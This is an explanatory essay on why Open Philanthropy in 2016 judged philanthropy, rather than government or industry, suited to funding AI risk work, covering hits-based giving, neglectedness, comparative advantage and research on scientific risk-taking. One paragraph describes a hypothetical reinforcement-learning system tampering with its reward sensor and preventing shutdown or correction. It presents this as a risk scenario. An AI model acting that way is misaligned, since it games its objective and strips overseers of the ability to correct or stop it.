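# Why philanthropy, rather than government or industry, was seen as suited to AI risk in 2016

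## AI risk and its funders in 2016

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic accidents with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), catastrophic misuse of it, or loss of human control over it. Very few people did this work in the mid-2010s, and private donors provided much of their funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that chose grants mainly for one wealthy couple, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and it later became the field's main funder.

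Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly explained its choice to fund work on AI risk. In April 2016 he made a general case for "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. In May he argued that AI risk in particular was an outstanding cause for a philanthropist. These arguments are separate, since someone could agree that foundations should fund projects likely to fail but doubt that AI risk was a good choice, or think the risk serious but want governments to deal with it.

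### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. Karnofsky (2017) recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, in 2011 to consider giving opportunities in any sector, and took Good Ventures as a partner. The partners renamed their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became a separate organisation on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky was therefore still writing from inside GiveWell in 2016, although by then most staff worked on only one of the two projects, and their methods had little in common. GiveWell looked for proven programmes to recommend to donors of all sizes, while Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich donors and accepted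 debatable judgement calls.

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy's staff investigated causes and recommended grants, which Good Ventures or another charitable vehicle then paid. Most "Open Philanthropy grants" of 2016 were therefore Tuna and Moskovitz's money, given on the advice of Karnofsky's staff. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes.

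### Transformative AI, accidents and misuse

Karnofsky did not rest the case on "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", the terms most people used for very advanced AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed "transformative AI" instead: roughly, AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which a system counts if it fits any one of these descriptions:

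- It could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some further technology, and that technology becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

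Neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. The breadth of the definitions matters for the later argument. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a general audience, had defined a superintelligence as an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. A system that could only speed up one important science would fall well short of that but might still be transformative. Because there are more ways to reach transformative AI than superintelligence, a forecaster can give it a higher probability without contradiction.

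The dangers fell into two main categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is that AI, or some powerful technology it helps to develop, ends up serving authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power. Accident risk covers unintended harm, including harm from a capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal and that people can no longer stop. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the May 2016 case for the cause, Karnofsky listed several ways this could happen. For example, programmers might specify a goal that differs from the one they have in mind, or a system might fail to notice that its circumstances have changed since training.

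His worked example came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most of a numerical reward. The AI laboratory DeepMind had trained such a system on Atari video games, with the score as the reward. It played many of them very well, since the way to raise the score within a game is to play better. A more capable system operating in the wider world could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always reads the maximum, and then keep people from shutting the system down or undoing the change. That would be a formally correct solution to the problem its designers set. Testing might well miss this strategy, because a system could discover and carry it out only once it was sophisticated enough and had enough contact with the real world.

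Karnofsky thought that neither kind of risk applied to the AI systems of 2016, and he expected AI to do more good than harm. His rough impression was that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was low, given the precautions people would take, but the researchers he talked to disagreed enormously about it. He also named a third group of risks, mainly job losses and inequality from automation. He gave these less weight because he thought they would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and they looked less extreme and somewhat less neglected.

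### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose causes before it chose grants. It used "cause" to mean the whole field around a problem, such as preventing pandemics or reducing animal suffering. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* sets out three criteria that staff used to compare causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and how much good a major breakthrough would do. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. Staff looked for causes that were strong on "some combination" of the three, without using a formula. They began with a few conversations and some background reading, and went deeper where a cause seemed promising.

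Unlike the other criteria, neglectedness describes other funders rather than the problem itself. It is based on diminishing returns, since the first million dollars in an empty field should buy more than the hundredth million in a crowded one. How neglected a problem appears therefore depends heavily on whose money one counts. The older wording covers attention from anyone and mentions philanthropists in particular. The short version that Coefficient Giving published in 2025 refers only to the philanthropic resources a cause already attracts, so a problem could still count as neglected even if governments and companies spend heavily on it.

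Karnofsky rated AI risk higher on importance and neglectedness than on tractability. He called it highly neglected and something of an outlier in importance. He judged importance by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. The stakes were so large that even a 10% chance of the problem mattering within 20 years would make it more important than the American policy issues that Open Philanthropy had looked at. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, since work on such a remote technology could easily be futile. He had become more optimistic because he now thought the technology might arrive sooner and because researchers had shown him technical problems that they could start on at once, but in May 2016 he still claimed no more than "a reasonable amount of potential". He also argued that even if the early research came to nothing, funding it would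 increase the number of capable people thinking about the risks.

### The 20-year estimate

The argument about the patience of foundations relies on when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%.

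This estimate is a minimum probability rather than a predicted date. It is compatible with a 90% chance that transformative AI is not developed by 2036, and Karnofsky considered it quite plausible that such AI was more than a century away.

Karnofsky admitted that the evidence was thin. In the survey he considered most useful, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, but Karnofsky suspected that most of the respondents were answering off the cuff. He learned little from trends in computing power. He put much more weight on long discussions with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they were trying to list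 the main kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's pooled guesses pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

All three advisors were close friends of Karnofsky's, and he said they were not a representative sample of the field. The conversations were mostly undocumented, so an outside reader in 2016 had little to check, and Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect to be highly convincing. To show that the figure was not arbitrary, he compared it with the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years, which he put at 5% or less.

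Karnofsky's estimate has held up well so far. Open Philanthropy still described the view as very contentious in a later note on what it meant by transformative AI. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen, who were then leading the organisation, wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the number had felt very bold in 2016 and that such early views now looked accurate or even conservative. They were judging their own organisation's forecast, and the 20 years run until 2036. But progress in AI since 2016 fits Karnofsky's minimum estimate far better than it fits the belief, common among his critics at the time, that such systems were centuries away.

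Twenty years is a very long time for a company or an elected government, but Karnofsky called it "urgent" for a philanthropist, because philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it supported the slow growth of organisations and research fields. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was negligible, he would still have kept AI risk as a focus area but ranked it lower. His estimate put the danger near enough to justify starting at once, while leaving enough time for slow work to succeed. A forecast of three years would have left too little time to build a research field.

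### Who was already paying

Two small institutes did nearly all the work on AI risk in 2014, according to a 2017 overview from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI safe. The other was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary investigation from 2015 with the same main title as Karnofsky's later essay, put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million. Both estimates are rough. The FHI estimate came from a conversation with a staff member, who gave a budget of about £700,000 for 2013, and FHI also studied threats to humanity other than AI. The MIRI estimate was based on the $1,237,557 it received in contributions in 2014. MIRI's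 budget grew to $1.75 million in 2016.

Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, stood out against these sums. In January 2015 the entrepreneur gave it $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that $6 million of this went to the first round of grants and had to be spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the institute named 37 research teams that would share about $7 million and held back the programme's remaining $4 million for whichever areas came to look most promising (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

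Open Philanthropy's own giving was still modest. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI, despite what its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) calls strong reservations about the research agenda. Its largest grant in the field that year was $5.5 million to launch a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on that grant, put Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk up to then at around $7.5 million. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that he saw few grants ready to make.

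Other private donors were also starting to fund research on AI's effects. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, gave Cambridge University just over $15 million for a ten-year centre on the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI, according to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). In January 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network each put $10 million towards a $27 million fund for research on the social impacts of AI, according to GeekWire.

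These gifts complicate the claim that AI risk was neglected. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that, apart from Musk, he knew of no similarly large private funder focused on the risks of advanced AI, and Musk had by then turned most of his attention to the new research company OpenAI. Yet five months earlier Leverhulme had made a larger gift than Musk's. Karnofsky's statement is consistent with that gift only if "focused on potential risks" excludes a centre that also studies the benefits of AI. Excluding such a centre is defensible, since little of its budget may go to catastrophic risk, but including it makes the cause look less neglected. Karnofsky thought the case for neglect was fairly strong, with "plenty of room for doubt".

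The three criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability help compare problems, but they do not show who should fund the work. A problem can meet all three and still be the wrong job for a foundation if a government or company could take it on while giving up less of its other useful work. Economists say the institution that gives up least has a comparative advantage, even if another would do the job better in absolute terms. So even if Karnofsky was right that somebody should have been doing this work in 2016, that does not settle whether a foundation, a government or a company was best placed to pay for it.

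## The argument that philanthropy had a comparative advantage

A month before he made the case for prioritising AI risk, Karnofsky gave reasons why philanthropists, more than other institutions, should fund projects that will probably fail. They take up one paragraph of *Hits-Based Giving*, an essay published on Open Philanthropy's blog on 4 April 2016 that is mostly about how to choose grants. The essay mentions AI once, as a subject on which the staff knew more than they could document. In May, Karnofsky described the decision to prioritise AI risk as consistent with the essay's approach.

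### Expected value and risky grants

Karnofsky started with the rule that funders should prefer the grant with the higher expected value. He illustrated it with two imaginary $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the rule ranks them as equally good, and a funder who follows it has no general preference for safe or risky grants. Open Philanthropy would therefore consider funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would be valuable enough.

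The two grants in the example are equally good only if the risky one has a 10% chance of success. If the real chance were 5%, the risky grant would prevent only 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the safe one. With most real grants, nobody can tell 10% from 5%. The organisation's current restatement, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the example but adds a warning that staff suspect their estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. They treat this as a practical reason to lean towards lower-risk grants.

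Maximizing expected value allows for risky grants but does not imply that the best grants will often be risky. To argue that they often would be, Karnofsky drew on the history of philanthropy, an analogy with venture capital (investment in young companies, where a few huge successes pay for many failures), and what philanthropists can do that other institutions cannot.

### The premises

Even major philanthropists tend to have less money than governments and for-profit investors. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich compared the Gates Foundation's grants of about $3 billion a year with the more than $350 billion a year that American companies and the federal government together spent on research and development. Open Philanthropy was far smaller than the Gates Foundation. A foundation that simply adds its money to work that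 governments already support on a large scale will barely change total spending.

What philanthropists have instead, Karnofsky argued, is freedom. They are much less constrained than governments and investors by the need to make a profit or to justify their work to a wide audience. He thought this let them support:

- new and unproven ideas;
- work that may take many decades to have an effect;
- work whose importance only someone with deep knowledge can recognise, and which is hard to defend to outsiders;
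- a number of projects that fail, in order to find the ones that succeed.

He concluded that philanthropists who fund long shots with a large potential payoff are "doing what they do best, relative to other institutions".

Philanthropists do not need to make a profit, which matters most when nobody can sell the result of the work. Even a patient company that is willing to fail might decline to pay for a discovery that its competitors could use for free. Philanthropists can also fund work without having to win over a wide audience, which helps most when the work is hard to explain. Karnofsky's example was macroeconomic stabilisation, the policies that governments and central banks use to limit recessions. He thought it was enormously important but so esoteric that funders neglected parts of it. A funder who backs only what outsiders can easily understand will end up with causes of broad appeal,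 which probably have plenty of money already.

A foundation that answers to neither shareholders nor voters could still insist on results within three years. To wait for decades, it also needs large reserves and a patient donor.

Tolerance of failure is the least distinctive item on the list. The venture capitalists in Karnofsky's own analogy also expect most of their investments to disappoint, but they need the rare success to pay them back. A foundation can make the same kind of bet when success would benefit the public and return nothing to the funder. That is a much stronger argument for philanthropy than tolerance of failure alone.

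The best-known wording of the argument, that governments must answer to voters and businesses to shareholders, comes from a later version by Coefficient Giving. In 2016, Karnofsky described the constraints more loosely and did not explain how governments or companies make decisions about risky research.

### The Green Revolution, the pill and the conservative legal movement

Karnofsky offered three cases in which donors had no clear reason to expect success, but their funding had enormous effects. He chose the cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

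The first was the Green Revolution. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation hired a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed more productive crops for poor countries. The work began in Mexico and spread to other climates, and India went from importing wheat to exporting it. Karnofsky cited a popular estimate, taken from Wikipedia, that the new crops saved more than a billion people from starvation.

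The contraceptive pill was a much cheaper bet. Katharine McCormick, a feminist and philanthropist, paid for crucial early research on the advice of the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger. Jonathan Eig's history *The Birth of the Pill* credits her as its sole funder. The researchers could not go ahead without a $40,000 cheque from her, according to *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an interview with Karnofsky (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

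Karnofsky relied on the political scientist Steven Teles when discussing the conservative legal movement. Teles argued that conservative donors had spent heavily on long-term goals without being able to predict success, and had eventually changed how the American legal profession operates and raised the intellectual standing of conservatism.

These stories show that philanthropy can have very large effects, but they show an advantage over other funders only if nobody else would have paid. Karnofsky argued plausibly that government and other funders neglected research on the pill because birth control was so controversial. He said less about the Green Revolution. He told Wiblin and Harris that reducing poverty abroad was not yet much of a priority, that governments were often bureaucratic and tended to do what was already socially accepted, and that a government would not necessarily have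 funded the work. A government might still have funded it five or ten years later, in which case the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit only for making the Green Revolution happen sooner.

Coefficient Giving has since replaced the example of the conservative legal movement with that of the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from the March of Dimes despite the scepticism of many scientists. The new example fits the argument less well in one respect, because the March of Dimes collected small gifts from millions of Americans and so depended on a wide audience, yet still backed a disputed scientific idea.

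Anyone who looks only at famous successes will overrate the strategy that produced them, an error known as survivorship bias. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (Karnofsky, 2012), Karnofsky reviewed a casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation projects and complained that it contained no failures, so he could not tell what had generally worked. In a footnote to the 2016 essay, he acknowledged possible survivorship bias but said he had not drawn his examples from a huge pool. He argued that each of these donors, before making their gifts, would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue.

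This is a fair reply to the worry that he had picked three lucky donors out of thousands. But it does not show how many of the same donors' other grants failed, and two years later he called the case studies "cherry-picked". His better defence was that successes this large would make up for a great many failures. In his example, $1 million reliably prevents 500 deaths. At that rate, saving a billion lives would cost $2 trillion. Even if the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of the credit, its one success was worth as much as $20 billion of safe grants.

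The past hits were probably large enough to make up for many failed projects, but they don't show how likely a new funder is to find another hit. A December 2016 post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 for someone to do it. Coefficient Giving reports no overall success rate, but it now names some bets that have not succeeded. These include research on gene drives to suppress malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of which failed to win the proposed funding.

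Philanthropy's best role may also change over time. Of the casebook's 100 cases, 78 dated from after 1950, yet nine of the 14 that most impressed Karnofsky were older. He suggested that doing good had become more crowded. American government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009, and spending on education from 1.07% to 6.16%. In 1927 a foundation could make a difference by piloting rural hospitals, but by 2012 he saw few openings like that.

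### A worked example of comparative advantage

Karnofsky asked what philanthropists are "structurally better-suited" to do than other institutions. That phrase could describe either an absolute or a comparative advantage. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a state and a foundation can each spend $1 million on either mature research, which has well-established methods, or speculative research. The units measure how much useful work the money buys.

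| Funder | Mature research per $1 million | Speculative research per $1 million | Mature units given up for each speculative unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Foundation | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| State, after it improves at speculative research | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The state starts with an absolute advantage in both kinds of research, meaning it is better at both. But it gives up five units of mature research for each unit of speculative research it funds, while the foundation gives up only 2.5. The foundation therefore has the comparative advantage in speculative research, even though it is worse at it than the state.

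Suppose the foundation and the state each have $1 million, and society wants 1.6 units of speculative research. If the foundation does that work, it uses all its money, and the state produces 10 units of mature research. If the state does the speculative work instead, it spends $800,000 on it and produces two mature units with the rest, while the foundation produces four, for a total of six. Society therefore gets four more units of mature research, and the same amount of speculative research, when the foundation does the speculative work.

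The state could improve, perhaps by setting up an agency with more freedom to take risks. If $1 million then bought it five speculative units, it would give up two mature units for each one, compared with the foundation's 2.5. The comparative advantage would pass to the state, even though the foundation had not become any worse. At four speculative units per $1 million, neither would have the advantage.

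A foundation can also lose its comparative advantage if it has a better alternative use for its money. If $1 million from the foundation bought nine units of mature research instead of four, the foundation would give up more than 5.6 mature units for each speculative one, and the state should do the speculative work, even without improving. This matters for Good Ventures, which did have a good alternative, since GiveWell estimated that its top charities could prevent an infant's death for every few thousand dollars. *Hits-Based Giving* compares the freedoms of different institutions but not what each would give up, so it makes a foundation's comparative advantage plausible without demonstrating it.

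Neglectedness is a separate matter, because nothing in the table depends on how much anyone already spends. If states were paying for thousands of units of speculative research, the foundation's cost would still be 2.5, but the field would be crowded and another unit might be worth very little. Everyone might also neglect a project that only a state could sensibly pay for, such as an enormous laboratory. The foundation would then do better to press the state to build it than to pay for a small part of it.

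Karnofsky's practical advice was closer to the economic idea of comparative advantage than his definition was. He urged funders to learn who else was active in a field and to hesitate over projects that seemed a natural fit for another funder. That funder might be about to pay for the project, in which case the grant would only speed it up a little, or might have already declined it for a good reason.

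### What the May essay said about AI

Karnofsky applied this reasoning briefly in the AI essay. He called philanthropy "well-suited to low-probability, long-term investments" and wrote that one of the things it was best placed to do was provide steady, long-term support while fields and institutions grew. A funder who does this has to choose groups largely for their leadership and mission, because the groups cannot yet show an immediate effect. The grants he had in mind included funding for academic centres, workshops, fellowships and individual researchers.

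The second claim differs slightly from the argument of the April essay. A funder seeking a few big hits needs to tolerate failure, and may do well to drop disappointing projects quickly. But a new field needs lasting support, because students will not train for a subject if the money may vanish before they graduate, and a young institute can spend years hiring before it has much to show. A venture capitalist who is excellent at finding hits might therefore be a poor patron of a new field. Karnofsky wanted AI risk to have a funder who would both pursue big hits and support the field for the long term.

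He said much less about why governments and companies would fail to do the job. In the essay, he discussed governments mainly as regulators who might act too soon. On public funding, he said little more than that interested government funders seemed to be working under heavy constraints. On companies, he warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions. But he also listed among his reservations the possibility that well-funded AI labs and researchers would pursue essentially every useful angle themselves, making Open Philanthropy's efforts superfluous. He was betting that this would not happen, but he offered no theory of why.

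Several of the advantages he did claim were specific to Open Philanthropy. It knew the small organisations that already worked on AI risk, and one of its staff, Daniel Dewey, had worked at two of them. It was also getting to know mainstream AI researchers. Over a couple of months, its staff had requested 35 conversations with researchers outside their circle and held 25, making a particular effort to find sceptics. These contacts were a good reason for Open Philanthropy to enter the field, but another foundation would not have had them, and a government agency could have acquired them with a few good hires.

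An explanation of why governments and companies would neglect these risks came only later. In 2018 Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that neither governments nor corporations had an incentive to worry about extremely bad but very unlikely outcomes. Berger and Oehlsen gave a fuller explanation in 2025 in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*. They argued that reducing catastrophic risk from AI is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they have paid, so companies have too little commercial reason to supply it. Berger and Oehlsen also wrote that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and that governments and civil society have been slow to respond to the technology. Because the risks are global and unprecedented, they argued, reducing them has neither a large natural market nor a democratic constituency.

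This argument is stronger than the one from 2016 because it gives specific reasons why other institutions would do too little. It also benefited from hindsight. As evidence about competition, Berger and Oehlsen cited employees of leading AI companies who said they would rather move more cautiously but felt that rivals were forcing the pace. Karnofsky had no such testimony to cite in May 2016, so his decision should not be judged as if he did.

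### Older theories of nonprofits and foundations

Since the 1970s, economists had been trying to explain why nonprofit organisations do work that governments or businesses might have done. *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (Weisbrod, 1972) offered one explanation based on voting. A democratic government tends to supply as much of a public good as the median voter wants, meaning the voter in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want. Suppose five voters want the government to spend $0, $0, $1 million, $2 million and $50 million on something. Under majority rule it spends $1 million, because at least three of the five would vote against any other amount. The voter who wanted $50 million is badly dissatisfied and so has a reason to donate.

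AI risk in 2016 fits Weisbrod's model well. A few people cared about it intensely, and there is little sign that the median voter wanted any public money spent on it. The model also implies that private donors should matter less once ordinary voters start to worry, because the government will then supply more. But it explains who will pay for the work, not who would do it at the least cost. Donors in the model differ from the majority only in wanting more of the good, which gives no reason to think they are better at picking risky research or more patient with it.

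The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that people use nonprofits instead of companies because of "contract failure", which occurs when the person paying cannot check what they are getting. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor who pays for famine relief in a foreign country. The donor cannot see whether the food arrives, so a company could keep the money. A nonprofit is not allowed to distribute profits to owners, so its managers have less to gain by cheating. In *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, Hansmann (1981) also treated public goods and complex personal services, such as nursing, as cases of contract failure.

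Research on AI risk is about as hard for a donor to check as famine relief. Someone who gave $1 million to a company for safety research could not easily tell whether the company did more of it or just spent less of its own money. On Hansmann's account, that is a reason to give to a university or an independent institute instead. It does not show that the donor should be a foundation, since a government agency could make the same grant. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) also concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies, and that Hansmann's followers made the wrong comparison when they compared what nonprofit and company managers gain from cheating.

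Reich's work comes closest to Karnofsky's argument, although he started out suspicious of foundations. He considers them an oddity in a democracy because they amplify the voices of the rich, with little accountability and generous tax subsidies. In his 2016 article *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*, he nonetheless defended them on the ground of "discovery", meaning that they can experiment with social policy over a longer period than other institutions can. If an experiment works, citizens and officials may come to approve of it and adopt it.

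In Boston Review he explained why governments find this hard. His first example was the political controversy after the National Endowment for the Arts supported an award for Andres Serrano's photograph *Piss Christ* (he mistakenly named the humanities endowment). His second was a bill the Senate had recently passed to defund nearly all the political science that the National Science Foundation supported. A foundation has no legislature that can punish it for an unpopular grant. It can also make discoveries at a lower cost to the public, since most of its money is private even after accounting for the tax subsidy.

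Reich's examples show how politics discourages public funders from unusual projects, which Karnofsky's essay did not explain. They also show the limits of this mechanism, because in both cases public money reached the controversial work before politicians objected. Reich also saw the National Science Foundation as one of the ways a democracy can pay for discovery.

Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, one of the replies to Reich, makes a similar point about time. Legislatures give too much weight to the present, as their stopgap budgets and all-night sessions suggest, and there is evidence that administrations try to boost the economy before elections. A foundation can correct for this if it outlasts the election cycle, even if it doesn't last forever. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away the great majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, which would still allow decades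 of support for a field, more than enough to cover Karnofsky's 20 years.

### Having freedom and using it

Some of the premises are facts about how foundations are set up. Foundations have less money than states, they do not have to earn a profit, and voters cannot remove their staff. Anyone can check these facts in financial accounts and the law, and in 2016 they applied to the most cautious foundation as much as to Open Philanthropy.

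The other premises are guesses about behaviour. Karnofsky's argument assumed that governments and companies would be cautious in practice, and that foundations would use their freedom on risky, slow and unpopular work. But foundations are equally free to fund conventional projects, such as a hospital named after the donor. Karnofsky knew this, and told Wiblin and Harris that causes which are easy to understand and emotionally appealing attract a lot of money, and that experienced foundations commonly advise new donors to begin with their personal passions. If most foundations behave like that, the argument supports only the unusual ones that do not.

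Reich also said he did not know whether foundations really undertake the bold experiments that their legal form allows. Larry Kramer, who had recently become president of the Hewlett Foundation, had said that public scrutiny kept him accountable. Reich replied in Boston Review that this kind of accountability was unwelcome, because a foundation anxious about its reputation will be less willing to fail.

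Open Philanthropy's own rules suggest that its freedom from an audience needed protecting. Even with two sympathetic donors, its staff had colleagues, readers and approvers to satisfy. Karnofsky feared that staff would worry about defending grants in public and avoid good ones that were hard to explain. So staff recommended grants in internal documents, and other people wrote the public versions after the main decision. By 2018 the organisation also had a "50/40/10" rule for the programme officers who ran each cause. Karnofsky and Tuna, who approved the grants, had to be convinced of the case for half of an officer's grants by value. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might be convinced if they knew more. The last 10% were approved within 24 hours unless one of them saw a serious problem.

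Freedom from outside pressure lets a foundation support good ideas that everyone else has missed. Another drawback of that freedom is that mistakes are harder to notice, so a foundation may keep supporting an idea that everyone else was right to reject. A foundation with a bad strategy still has plenty of applicants, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers. As Karnofsky pointed out, nearly everyone who advises a foundation also has a reason to flatter it, because they hope for its money now or later. He admitted in *Hits-Based Giving* that a funder who backs unpopular ideas on thin evidence will look overconfident and underinformed, and runs a real risk of being both.

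## Whether foundations take more scientific risk than governments

Before Karnofsky wrote his essays, economists had tested a similar idea on American medical research, where a rich private institute and a much larger government agency fund similar scientists. Others had traced where science donors send their money. The two lines of research suggest that a private funder can get bolder research by changing the terms of its grants, but that most donors give to universities and subjects that are already well funded.

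### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and the NIH advised him to drop it. Capecchi spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, knowing he would lose his grant if he had nothing to show by the renewal date. The method worked, and in 2007 it earned him a share of a Nobel Prize.

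Public money paid for this breakthrough only because Capecchi ignored the funder's advice. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined whether scientists take more gambles like his when the funder makes them less dangerous. It compared the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit that was spending almost $700 million a year.

A standard NIH grant typically lasted three years, paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI appointed people instead of funding projects. It usually gave them five years, let them change direction, and kept paying for two more years if it decided not to renew. Its first review was also more lenient than its second. Among the scientists in the study, 15.5% lost their appointment at the first review and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second, and how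 much they had published affected the outcome only at the second.

HHMI does not choose its scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues had to build a comparison group. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. By the time of their appointment, the HHMI scientists had already published an average of 8.5 papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences, against 3.7 for the prize winners. The researchers therefore dropped people who had no reasonable match, gave extra weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

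An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also moved into slightly newer topics and returned less often to their old ones. But for the first three years they published at much the same rate as the comparison group, so a funder judging the programme then would have seen no benefit. The gap opened only after four or five years.

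If HHMI scientists were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. They did publish 35% more "flops", meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of riskier research, because merely picking rising stars would not explain the extra flops. But the scientists' total output, estimated the same way, also rose by about a quarter, so flops grew only a little as a share of their papers. The jump in highly cited work and the change of topics are better evidence that these scientists were exploring.

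The most obvious alternative explanation is the generous budgets HHMI gave its scientists. Per dollar, they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The selection panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do their boldest work anyway. HHMI also appointed only elite scientists and gave them detailed feedback from other eminent scientists that would be hard to provide for thousands of people.

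Even taken at face value, the study's findings concern the terms of a grant, which a government could copy. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that the NIH would find this difficult because public agencies have to spread their money across many institutions, including less renowned ones, and because a grant for a project is easier to defend to Congress than a grant for a person. Their explanation fits Karnofsky's point about having to justify work to a wide audience, though they offered it as background and did not test it. A legislature that wanted bolder research could also relax these constraints, as Britain later tried to do with ARIA, a state research funder built to take risks.

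HHMI took less risk on the scientists it chose than on their projects. Its panels treated an NIH grant as a sign that a nominee could run a laboratory, so it often funded scientists whom the government had already vetted. A donor who wanted to fund work on AI risk in 2016 had far fewer people with such a record to choose from.

### Reviewers and novel proposals

Expert reviewers can be wary of new ideas even without political scrutiny. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school, which offered seed money for research on hormone-related diseases. They had 142 of the school's researchers each review 15 proposals chosen at random from 150. The reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

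To measure novelty, the researchers had a professional librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of possible keyword pairs in each proposal that had never appeared together in the published literature. A higher share meant a more novel combination of topics or methods.

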